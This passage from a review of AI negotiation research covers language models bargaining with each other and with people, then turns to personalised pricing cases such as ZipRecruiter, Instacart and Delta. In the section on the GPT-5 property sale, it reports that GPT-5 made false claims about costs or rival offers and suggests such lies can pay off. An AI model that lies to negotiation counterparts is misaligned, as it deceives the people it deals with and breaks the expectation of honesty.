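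More capable models don't always take more of the surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. In each one, the buyer and supplier had to agree on the order quantity and total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40.

A seller that doesn't know whether a buyer's demand is high or low can find out through its own offer. If it proposes a contract that only a high-demand buyer would want, a high-demand buyer will accept and a low-demand buyer will reply with a smaller order. Economic theory predicts that sellers who move first will make this offer and that negotiations will last 1.25 rounds on average. The model sellers instead opened with an average order of 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the two levels of demand, and negotiations lasted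 2.98 rounds. Like the models that gained nothing from an exact posterior, these sellers knew the probabilities but replaced them with an average.

Capability had its largest effect on the total surplus. The companies' flagship models achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4% for mid-tier models and 91.0% for the weakest tier. The weakest tier also agreed to contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagships never did so when bargaining with copies of themselves.

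The division of the surplus depended much more on patience. The researchers told both sides how much value each would lose with every round of delay. The experiment could explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and these figures accounted for 90% of that explained variation. In theory, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13% of the surplus, but the model buyers got 40.2%. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller should get about 91%, but the model buyers got 70.9%. The models therefore responded to explicitly stated urgency, but less than theory predicts. The results don't show whether patient models pressed their advantage or impatient ones gave way unprompted.

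Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually did better. GPT-5.2 took 64.8% of the surplus when selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini and 52.3% when buying from it. This fits Anthropic's Project Deal, where the larger Claude model got better prices than the smaller one. The pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when selling to the flagships from OpenAI and Google, although it was about as good as they were at creating surplus when each bargained with itself.

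Gemini 3 Pro did best in these contests between different companies' models, taking 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Like o3, it opened boldly, claiming 82 to 92% of the surplus in its first offer. It also departed further from the theoretical split than the other two flagships, usually in its own favour. A person who does badly against such a model can't tell from the price alone whether it read them accurately or just asked for a lot.

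### Training a model to bargain

General-purpose models learn to be helpful and agreeable, which prepares them poorly for haggling. Training them to bargain might close the gap between reading a counterpart and profiting from it. In a pilot study from April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models (8 billion and 14 billion parameters) in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for following the rules and for the surplus they won.

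Imitation learning roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in the deals they completed, but usually reduced the number of deals they made. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes, leaving most measures within about two percentage points of where they had started.

The two training stages look different if missed deals count as zero. Before training, the larger model, selling to GPT-4.1, completed 97.3% of the possible deals and took 39.4% of the surplus in them, or about 38% of all the surplus available. After imitation, it completed 49.3% of deals. Even at 68% of the surplus per deal, the highest figure for any price range, it would have taken less than 34% of the total. Reinforcement learning raised its share of the total to about 40%, so for this model, closing nearly every deal on modest terms earned more than holding out for better ones.

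The smaller model gives the opposite result. Its share of the available surplus as a buyer rose from about 12% to 28% after imitation, then fell to 14% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, whose surplus score was zero whether the model accepted a bad deal or walked away, so the score gave it no incentive to learn the difference. In negotiations where no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller model selling to o3-mini accepted a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

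Other training runs have done better. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a buyer with 30 billion parameters, trained this way, scored higher than much larger models without such training, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. "Verifiable" means a formula calculates the reward from the outcome, so no person has to judge whether the model bargained well.

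Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that talks privately with several buyers but can send only a limited number of messages. Reading people matters more here because the seller has to choose which buyers to message. Suppose one buyer bids $60 for the bicycle and would pay up to $65, while another bids $50 but would pay up to $90. General-purpose models tended to stay with the highest current bidder, which in this example would get them at most $65. The trained seller learned to test what the other buyers might pay and took substantially more surplus than frontier models. Its reward also included a penalty for selling below cost, the kind of correction that Bergemann and colleagues recommend.

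*Learning to Sell* extends this to a seller with several products and finds that training made the seller better at working out which buyers valued its products most. This suggests that a model can learn to read a counterpart and to profit from what it reads at the same time, particularly since the researchers gave the seller no rules for matching buyers to products. The trained seller matched or beat general-purpose models with more than a trillion parameters, and it coped with types of buyers and markets it hadn't met in training. But its buyers were simulated, and after training on thousands of them, the seller may have learned habits of theirs that people don't share.

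Another solution is to leave the price to a separate program. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues built nine negotiation engines for a simulated freight market and compared them with nine language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The language models lost significantly to the two strongest engines in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. These were small models on a single workstation, and one failed mainly because it took too long to reply, so frontier models might do much better. One of the two engines calculates the expected value of each possible price to choose its offers, which is the step language models seem to skip. A company could combine the two, as Meta did with Cicero, and let the language model hold the conversation while the engine sets the price. The quality of the offers would then depend directly on the quality of the estimate.

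## How AI negotiators fare against people

In most of the experiments described so far, language models bargained with programs or with each other. People may behave differently, since they sometimes refuse profitable offers out of resentment and may treat a machine less kindly than they would another person. Only a few experiments have had recent language models bargain with live people for measurable stakes, and the results are mixed.

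### Selling a property to GPT-5

The classroom exercise by Zhu and colleagues is the most direct test of an AI negotiator against people trained in negotiation. Students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school each sold a small property to GPT-5 in a text chat of up to six rounds. They negotiated only the price, and the two sides' limits were $200,000 apart. The students had volunteered for an exercise with a chatbot, so they knew they were facing an AI.

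Of 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. The researchers drew a balanced set of 68 from these, so that GPT-5 spoke first in half and had extra planning software in half. GPT-5 gained $120,551 on average and the student $79,449, giving GPT-5 60.3% of the surplus. The 95% confidence interval runs from 55.8% to 64.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5's larger share. If failed negotiations count as zero for both sides, GPT-5 got about 56% of the available surplus and the students about 37%.

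The students always sold, so some of GPT-5's share may come from being the buyer. In a related exercise from the same study, 13 language models haggled over the price of a home repair, each playing both homeowner and contractor. The researchers estimated that when two equally skilled models met, one role took about 59 to 62% of the surplus. If buyers had a similar advantage in the property sale, a student buyer might have done as well as GPT-5, but if sellers had the advantage, GPT-5 was better than its 60.3% suggests.

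But GPT-5 also did well in the repair exercise, where role can't explain its results because they were averaged over both roles. Against the other models, it took 63.1% of the surplus without the planning software and 60.3% with it, ranking first both times. It is probably good at haggling over a price with anyone. The students gave up about as much to it as other language models did, so the results don't suggest that it had any special insight into people.

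Bargaining over price alone might suit a model for several reasons. Many people find it awkward to make a bold opening offer and concede slowly, but a model can do both for six rounds. A model may also benefit from false claims about costs or rival offers, which are hard to check. GPT-5 made 0.29 false claims per message when it haggled with other models without the planning software. The students' incentives may also have mattered. They could win $200 in a lottery for completed deals, which rewarded them for reaching an agreement but not for getting a good price. They still had some reason to care about the price, because they received individual feedback and had to write about their performance.

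### A job offer with seven terms

Students did better than GPT-5 in a negotiation over seven terms of a job, including salary, start date and location. In 40 sessions, students took an average of 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%. The students played the recruiter in half of these sessions and the candidate in the other half.

The difference isn't statistically significant, and the confidence interval for the students' share runs from 44.5% to 62.9%. The data are about three times as likely if the two sides were evenly matched as if one was systematically better. The experiment would probably have detected a medium-sized advantage, but it could easily have missed a small one.

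The students were competitive with a strong opponent. GPT-5 used the planning software in every session, and with that software it had the highest rating of the 13 models when they played the same scenario against each other.

The two exercises differed in more than whether there were trades to find, so the results don't establish that people catch up because of the trades. The students had a lesson on bargaining over several terms immediately before the job negotiation, did the exercise as a take-home assignment instead of in class, and played both roles. Any of these differences could account for part of the change.

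Models may even be better than people at finding trades, though this depends heavily on the model. In a similar job scenario, 23 pairs of students reached deals worth 87.4% of the largest possible total surplus on average. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96.0%, but copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80.0%, and copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. These results are weak evidence of who would get the larger share if a student negotiated with one of these models.

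### People, language models and Bayesian agents in the same game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two kinds of AI in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another. If the first player trades a blue chip for the second player's green one, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. Each player proposes three trades, which the others can accept or refuse.

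The researchers recruited 216 people online and paid them what they gained in one of their two games. They then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and with Bayesian agents written for this game. A Bayesian agent starts by considering every possible set of values the other players might have. When someone accepts or refuses a trade, it discards the sets that would have led to a different answer. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, weighing its profit against the chance that anyone will accept, as the bicycle seller did when she chose her final price.

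The table shows the average total surplus of each group as a share of the most that the three players could have achieved together.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents did best, although their lead over people was statistically significant only in the games with three or four colours. They also made the greediest offers. In the three-colour game, an accepted trade earned the proposer an average of $3.17 among Bayesian agents, $1.21 among people and $0.44 among copies of GPT-4o. The other Bayesian agents often refused these offers, but a refusal only used up a turn, and everyone learned something about the players who refused.

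People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, even though they were playing with anonymous strangers. GPT-4o was more generous, giving about 1.8 chips for each one it received in its accepted trades. It reached a total similar to people's by trading very differently.

In this comparison, people played only with people, and each type of agent played only with its own kind. The figures measure how much value the three players created together, so they don't show whether Bayesian agents would outbargain people.

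The Bayesian agents might do worse against people because they assume that a player accepts any trade that brings a gain. Other Bayesian agents do, but a person might turn down a profitable trade that seems unfair. The agent would then permanently rule out the person's true values. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) has since used the same game to study people who have an AI advisor, coach or delegate.

### When people know that the other side is an AI

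*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment, mainly about fairness, held at the University of Osaka in March 2026. In it, 78 people, mostly students, played ten rounds of a bargaining game. One group of 26 played with each other, and another played with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The third group also played with GPT-5.4 but learned that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, which implied that the points they gave the AI could go to another participant.

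In each round, one player proposed how to split 100 points. If the other refused, they swapped roles for a second proposal, and if that was refused too, they swapped back for a third and final one. With each refusal, the first player's points shrank to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

If both players cared only about points, the first should offer just 16. In the final stage, the first player could claim nearly all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36 to them. To prevent that, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the middle stage, since 60% of 60 is 36. That would leave the second player 40 points, worth 16 to them after the delay, so an opening offer of 16 is just enough.

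People offered far more than this, but less to the AI than to each other.

| | Playing a person | Playing GPT-5.4 | Playing GPT-5.4, whose points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers of an equal split | 27 of 130 | 9 of 130 | 11 of 130 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| People's average points as first player | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
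| People's average points as second player | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

The 3.5-point drop in opening offers is modest, but it remained after the researchers controlled for experience and personal characteristics. People reported less anger and disappointment after playing the AI than after playing a person. They still refused its unequal offers about as often as those from people, so the AI gained no clear benefit from their calmer mood.

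Refusals almost disappeared in Osaka when the AI's points might go to another participant. This is the more realistic condition, since a commercial AI negotiates for somebody, but customers may be less protective of a company's profits than participants were of each other's points.

GPT-5.4 did not tailor its offers, opening at 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. It had no memory of earlier rounds and so no information about each person, and the researchers used its default settings without asking for extra reasoning. In the standard AI condition, it also refused 20 opening offers and would have earned more by accepting each one. Its counteroffers would have let it keep 42 points on average, but these were worth only about 17 after the delay. People often did the same, presumably to punish an unfair split. GPT-5.4 may have been imitating them, or it may have failed to calculate how much the delay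 would reduce its points.

People's attitudes to AI bargainers vary across the other experiments that Fu and colleagues review. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to reject a bad offer if it came from an AI. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found little difference overall. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many participants gave up money to face a human instead. Most of these games involved a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which may be one reason their results differ from those of the Osaka study.

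People may also defer to a machine. Shen and Jin (2024) found that people in imagined shopping negotiations adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm made the offer, because they thought the algorithm was better informed. The effect was strongest among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. If the same happens in real sales, a seller could gain from a reputation for accurate prediction even if its predictions were poor.

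Chen and Huang (2026) used a setup closer to business bargaining, in which people acted as retailers buying from language-model suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. The models got higher wholesale prices only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not talk.

### Models that gave everything away

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about language models. The researchers used a house sale in which the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In an existing set of negotiations between people, the median price was $230,000, halfway between those limits. The researchers then had four small OpenAI models each negotiate 100 sales against a copy of itself. The median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini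 and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

At $225,000, the buyer gets the whole surplus. The same model played both sides, so it appears to negotiate very well as the buyer and very badly as the seller. One reason the sellers did badly is that they often revealed their limits early, against their instructions.

The models also responded strangely to changes in bargaining power. When its instructions included details of the property, o4-mini settled at a median of $226,300 if the seller had a good outside option and plenty of time. If the seller had a poor outside option and was in a hurry, the price rose to $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. The human negotiations covered only the basic sale, so they can't show how well people would have adapted to the same changes.

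Shah and colleagues also report that the model buyers "anchored" at $225,000, while people anchored near the midpoint. They define an anchor in one place as the opening offer and in another as the level around which a negotiator's offers centre, which they estimate by fitting a curve. The human figures make more sense under the second definition, because buyers who opened at $230,000 would have had little left to concede before settling near that price. The models' $225,000 figure may therefore not be an opening offer, which weakens the evidence that models open at extremes.

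These results are compatible with GPT-5's success in the property sale because GPT-5 is a much stronger model. Zhu and colleagues' ratings imply that it would take about 62% of the surplus from o4-mini, even with o4-mini set to reason at length. Small models' bargains seem less stable in general. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, doubling the retail price of the goods shifted the surplus towards the buyer for GPT-5-mini and especially GPT-4o-mini, but changed the split much less for the larger flagship model.

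The task and the prompt are weaker explanations for the contrast. Both studies used a property sale in which only the price was negotiable, and GPT-5 took 58.1% of the surplus even without its planning software. The opponents did differ, and a small model that reveals its limit to a copy of itself might face a person who doesn't take advantage of that information. GPT-5 also may not adapt much to its counterpart, since it could have won 60% of the surplus through stubbornness alone.

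### Does "superhuman" fit?

There is only limited evidence that AI negotiators win more surplus than people. GPT-5 did better than trained students in the property sale, and Zhu and colleagues cite research in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform trained students. If a student buyer would have taken half of the surplus from the same sellers, GPT-5's advantage was about ten percentage points, which would be useful in a large purchase. GPT-5 showed no such advantage in the job negotiation.

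GPT-5.4 did not take more from people in Osaka than they took from each other. As first player, it earned at least 51.5 points per round, compared with 51.4 for people playing people. As second player, it earned about 34, compared with 38. These figures follow from the published acceptance rates and payoffs. GPT-5.4 might have done better if told to reason carefully.

None of these experiments shows that a model estimates people's limits better than human negotiators do. GPT-5's planning software kept private notes on what each student seemed to want and would refuse. The researchers knew the students' true limits, but they measured outcomes, honesty and arithmetic, not the accuracy of those notes. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues in which models were worse than people at tracking a negotiator's beliefs and intentions.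 Newer models may have closed that gap.

The bargaining experiments have not tested whether an AI can predict people's choices better than people can predict their own, because none of them asked participants beforehand what they would accept.

It is also unclear whether reading people better would have improved the results. The closest test compared GPT-5 with and without planning software that inferred the student's priorities and limits before each message. Students lost 62.4% of the surplus when GPT-5 had the software and 58.1% when it didn't. With 34 sessions in each group, a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The software also planned tactics, so even a clear difference would not have shown that reading people caused it.

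When models negotiated job offers with copies of themselves, the researchers tested tracking the other side's priorities separately from planning. Tracking alone significantly raised the total surplus for three of 12 models, not including GPT-5. This suggests that tracking can help a weaker model find trades, but not that it helps a strong one take more from a person.

Experiments with simulated counterparts give little more support. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, accurate information about the other side's priorities didn't reliably help the model that had it. *TERMS-Bench* tested models with the counterpart's messages removed, leaving only its offers. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-4o-mini all did at least as well without the messages against five of the six types of counterpart. The exception was a type whose messages contained distinctive information, so the models could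 use messages when they were informative.

The Bayesian agents in the chip game used their beliefs about other players to make profitable offers, but they also calculated each offer's expected gain precisely. Qian and colleagues did not test agents that made equally precise calculations without learning from refusals, so it is unknown how much the learning added to the agents' profits.

Researchers could test whether an AI negotiator gains from reading people by assigning each person a limit and having the same model bargain with its own estimate of that limit, the true figure, or a misleading one. If the model took more surplus when its information was better, the difference would show how much reading the person mattered.

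## Personalised pricing: predicting willingness to pay across a market

A company with thousands of customers can't haggle with each of them as the bicycle seller does, but it can use earlier customers' choices to predict what the next one will pay. In economics, a customer's willingness to pay is the highest price they would accept. Personalised pricing means charging a person a price based on data about that person. Critics call it surveillance pricing, a term also used in some of the bills that would restrict it. Several well-known cases given that name may not be personalised pricing. The most detailed field experiment involved employers paying to advertise jobs, rather than people buying groceries or plane tickets.

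### From customer data to a price

The company starts by collecting data on each customer, such as their location, past purchases or answers to a registration form. It also needs to know how similar customers respond to different prices. The most reliable way to learn this is to show customers randomly chosen prices and record who buys. Ordinary sales records can mislead, because a hotel that charges most when demand is highest might conclude that high prices attract guests.

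Next, the company fits a demand model to the results. A common one gives the probability that a customer buys at price p as

probability of buying = 1 / (1 + exp(bp − a))

Here a reflects how much the customer wants the product, and b reflects how sensitive they are to its price. The company estimates both from the customer's data. Suppose two customers both have a = 0, but b is 0.01 for one and 0.005 for the other.

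The company then chooses the price with the highest expected profit for each customer, using the same rule as the bicycle seller's final offer. If the product costs nothing to supply, the best prices are about $128 and $256, so the customer who is half as sensitive to price pays twice as much. If both had to pay the same price, the best price would be about $190. Charging them different prices raises the company's average revenue by 7.5%.

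Finally, the company tests these prices on new customers and updates the model. The test matters because a model can fit the first group of customers partly by picking up coincidences in their data.

The bicycle seller can make another offer when the buyer refuses one, whereas an online shop usually uses a shopper's refusal to better predict what the next shopper will pay. The shopper who refused can't make a counteroffer. They also may not know that other people see a different price, in which case they have little reason to refuse out of resentment.

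Random price testing also avoids the lopsided feedback that leads hagglers to underestimate how far the other side would go. If a company shows some customers prices it considers too high and they buy anyway, it learns that its estimate of what they would pay was too low.

### Four reasons for different prices

Two people can see different prices for the same product without either price being personalised.

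| Practice | Why the prices differ | Bicycle shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised pricing | Data about each person | A commuter sees $90 and a student sees $70 |
| Dynamic pricing | Supply, demand or time | Everyone pays $90 in May and $70 in November |
| Randomised price test | Chance | The website picks $70 or $90 by a coin toss |
| Targeted discount | Data about who should get money off | Everyone sees $90, but the student gets a $20 coupon |

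A targeted discount can lead to the same prices as personalised pricing. The commuter pays $90 and the student pays $70 in both cases. With the discount, however, the commuter can see the list price and knows that nobody pays more, though they may not know that someone else got a coupon.

A randomised test doesn't use personal data to set prices, but a company can use its results to build a model that does. The same company may therefore run a randomised test one month and personalise its prices the next.

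### ZipRecruiter's experiments

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) carried out the whole process with ZipRecruiter, which matches job seekers with employers and charges only the employers. In 2015, the company was reconsidering the $99 a month it charged small employers, which typically had fewer than 50 employees and one to three jobs to fill.

In the first experiment, ZipRecruiter showed each of the 7,867 employers who reached the payment page one of ten prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. At $99, 24% subscribed, compared with 18% at $199 and 11% at $399. Quadrupling the price cut new subscriptions by only slightly more than half. Serving another subscriber cost the company almost nothing, so it had been charging far less than the most profitable price.

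Before seeing a price, each employer had described its business and the job, including the location, the type of work and the benefits on offer. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables and let each one affect both a and b. With so many variables, a model can easily fit noise, so they used LASSO, which drops variables that add little. They also estimated the model 100 times on reweighted versions of the data and chose prices that did well on average across the 100 estimates. This accounts for uncertainty, as the bicycle seller did when she weighed three possible limits instead of pricing at her average estimate.

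The table shows the model's predictions. The dollar amounts in the last two columns are monthly averages over all employers who reach the payment page, including those who don't subscribe.

| Pricing | Share who subscribe | Revenue | Employers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price, $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personalised, $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalised, capped at $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

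Personalised prices without a cap would raise revenue by 19% over the best single price of $327 and reduce employers' total surplus by 25%. Total surplus would fall even though 63% of employers would be offered a price below $327, because the other 37% would lose much more than the majority would gain. Employers that offered more job benefits were more likely to lose, while small companies and those hiring part-time staff were more likely to gain.

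Whether this makes employers as a group worse off depends on how much weight each one gets. When Dubé and Misra gave more weight to employers with little surplus, uncapped personalised pricing raised employers' average welfare by 1% with a moderate concern for inequality and by 39% with a strong one.

The 25% loss is the least certain of the main results. About a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so the model's predictions of how employers would respond to them are extrapolations. ZipRecruiter's managers were unlikely to consider prices above $499. Capping prices at that level reduces the employers' loss from 25% to 2% of their surplus, and ZipRecruiter still earns 8% more than it would at $327. The company's gain of $3.20 per employer exceeds the employers' loss of $1.94, so the total surplus rises slightly.

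Whether employers gain from personalised pricing also depends on the price used for comparison. No employer's personalised price was below the $99 ZipRecruiter used to charge, so nobody would have gained relative to that price. Dubé and Misra compare personalised prices with $327, the best single price, because they expect that a maturing company would have found it anyway. That comparison is reasonable for measuring what personal data adds, but an employer used to paying $99 would still experience a move to either $327 or a personalised price as an increase.

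In late 2015, they tested the prices on new employers.

| Price | Employers | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 1,360 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 1,430 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalised, $499 at most | 2,485 | 15% | $41.59 |

These results were close to the model's predictions. Personalised prices earned about 10% more revenue than a price of $249, but the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). The evidence that $249 earned more than $99 is much stronger. The experiment measured subscriptions and revenue, but the figures for employers' surplus depend on the demand model.

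ZipRecruiter raised its base price to $249 and kept it there until at least 2021. Most of the extra revenue had come from learning that employers in general would pay more, which required no personal data.

### Does more data hurt buyers?

Dubé and Misra also asked what would happen if a privacy rule limited which answers ZipRecruiter could use. They sorted the answers into six groups and tried 62 combinations of them. In every case, employers' total surplus was 13% to 30% lower than under a single price. But surplus did not always fall as ZipRecruiter used more data. Employers had 1.4% more surplus when it used all six groups than when it used one of the combinations of three.

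This fits segmentation theory, which holds that the effect on buyers depends on which facts the seller knows. A ban on one kind of data could therefore harm the buyers it is meant to protect. Even with all six groups, personalised pricing earned only about 30% of what ZipRecruiter could have made if it had known exactly how much each employer would pay.

Some kinds of data may predict willingness to pay better than others. Dubé and Misra cite a 2015 study by Shiller in which tailoring Netflix's prices to demographics alone would have raised its profits by only 0.8%. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), Shiller later found browsing histories highly effective for estimating the most people will pay. Browsing history may be a better guide to someone's interest in a product than their age or income.

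A more recent study, this time of individual consumers, also found that most buyers would gain. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues used data from Liftago, a taxi platform in Prague where drivers bid for each trip with a price and a waiting time. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, their account in Microeconomic Insights, covers 1.9 million ride requests from 114,000 riders between 2016 and 2018. Because many riders made repeated requests, the researchers could estimate how each one valued money and time. They then simulated what would happen if Liftago set the prices itself, so no rider paid a personalised fare.

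Personalised fares raised the platform's profits by about 8% and drivers' profits by about 13%, compared with a system that ignored riders' preferences. Riders' total surplus fell by 2 to 3%, but 62.5% of riders gained. Surplus nearly tripled for the riders most sensitive to both price and waiting, and fell by about half for those least sensitive to either. Everyone's combined surplus, including the platform's and drivers' profits, rose by about 5%.

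Riders would have lost far more from the earlier step of replacing the auction with prices set by Liftago. That step alone would have cut their surplus by about a third and nearly tripled the platform's profits. As at ZipRecruiter, the largest effect came from the company using its market power more fully, before it personalised any prices.

Buchholz and colleagues also simulated charging everyone more for a faster pickup, without using data on individual riders. This left riders slightly better off than uniform pricing did. It earned the platform most of what it could gain by personalising prices by riders' impatience, because impatient riders chose to pay for the faster pickup.

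Neither study shows what happens when rivals respond. *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026) cites work by Rhodes and Zhou on markets where only some companies can personalise prices. Those companies can win customers from rivals by selectively offering low prices, but profits can rise and consumers can end up worse off. Hepner is a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for laws against surveillance pricing.

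Both studies also depend on a demand model to estimate surplus from choices. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) offers a way to check such results after a company has started charging different groups different prices. The method finds the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus that are consistent with the market data. For example, it might show that buyers lost between $2 and $5 each. If the range included both gains and losses, the data alone couldn't show whether buyers were better off.

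### What pricing companies sell

Most retailers don't publish experiments like ZipRecruiter's. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered eight companies that provide pricing software or advice to hand over information. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) published early findings from its staff, based on documents from six of the companies: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey.

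FTC staff found three main kinds of tools. Some recommend prices, some sort customers into groups, and some decide which products a shopper sees first. The tools can use a shopper's location, past purchases, cursor movements, how much of a video they watch, and whether they leave items in a cart. Some tools combine records from websites, apps and shops into a single profile. Others set prices for a whole group of stores from aggregate sales data, which wouldn't count as personalised pricing.

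The six companies had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing shops, travel companies and online casinos. Some clients may have used only store-level pricing or targeted advertising, so the total doesn't show how many charged people individual prices. Several of the six companies claimed that their tools increased revenue by 2 to 5% or profit margins by 1 to 4%. These self-reported figures don't isolate the effect of personal data.

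The examples in the findings are mostly hypothetical. In one, a pharmacy leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to people who might stop shopping there. In another, a shop shows a new parent expensive baby thermometers first. Hepner uses this example to illustrate surveillance pricing, but the shop is changing the order of products on a page, not charging more for the same thermometer.

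The FTC voted 3–2 to let staff publish the findings. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the outgoing Democratic majority had rushed them out after receiving documents for only a couple of months. The findings establish that companies sell the technology for personalised pricing, but they can't show how often retailers use it.

Hepner describes two lawsuits that come closer to showing that named companies used personalised pricing. In 2022, seven California district attorneys alleged that Target's app raised prices when customers came near a store, in some cases by $100, because they had become less likely to shop elsewhere. In 2015, Farmers Insurance customers alleged that the company charged higher premiums to people its software judged less likely to leave. Both companies allegedly inferred that someone had a weak outside option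 and charged them more. Both settled before a court ruled.

### Instacart: different prices by chance

In September 2025, volunteers in several US cities opened Instacart, a grocery delivery service, and filled their carts with the same items from the same store at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative ran the study with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union and reported it in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Of 437 participants, 193 submitted data complete enough to analyse.

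About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and for some it was 23% higher. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C. cost from $3.99 to $4.79. The highest total for a basket was on average about 7% above the lowest. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart could explain the price differences, and found no statistically meaningful link. This agrees with Instacart's statement to them that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data in these tests. With 193 people spread over five shopping tests, the researchers could have missed a small effect, and they had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests. Still, the evidence points to a randomised price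 test rather than personalised pricing.

Instacart had the means to do more. Its website listed age, household income and purchase history among the information its pricing technology could use. It also told the researchers that brands advertising on its platform might use behavioural data to target discounts. In 2024, its chief executive said its tools helped show which product categories customers were more price-sensitive about, information a shop can use without knowing who is buying.

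Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. The estimate is the gap between a family that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart regularly reassigned families at random, the yearly difference would usually be much smaller.

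Shoppers objected even though the price differences appeared to be random. Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025 (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025).

### Delta: what counts as personal data?

Delta Air Lines uses pricing software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company. In November 2024, Delta said Fetcherr was managing 1% of its domestic schedule (AJC, 2025). Delta's president later told investors that the airline planned to extend this to 20% of domestic ticket pricing by the end of 2025 and eventually to all of it, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Chuy García, 2025).

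In July 2025, three senators said they feared that Delta would raise fares to each passenger's "pain point" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2025). Delta replied that it had never used, tested or planned any fare that set "individualized prices based on personal data", according to Skift's *Delta Responds to AI-Pricing Backlash*. It said the pricing software analysed aggregated data to support its staff, and that fares changed with market conditions. If that is accurate, Delta was using dynamic pricing, as airlines have for decades.

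Fetcherr had given people reason to suspect otherwise. In a blog post it has since removed, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Fetcherr said that past purchases and a customer's long-term value to the company could help create "a truly personalized offer". The brief also notes that companies sometimes define personal data narrowly, for example as names and email addresses, so Delta's denial might not cover browsing behaviour or a frequent-flyer number.

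The post describes what Fetcherr offered airlines in general, so it doesn't prove that Delta used those features. Delta's statements show that the software influences its fares, but not that two people searching for the same seat at the same moment see different prices because of who they are. Researchers could test for such differences with a study like the Instacart one, but they would need to rule out fare changes between searches.

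### Shops that haggle

Some online shops now let customers bargain with a chatbot. Oh Polly, a British fashion retailer, added one called Nibble. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *The price isn't right* describes a shopper who negotiated the price of a dress with it from £88 down to £76. In an earlier case reported by Fortune (2024), a software engineer negotiated 8% off a mattress.

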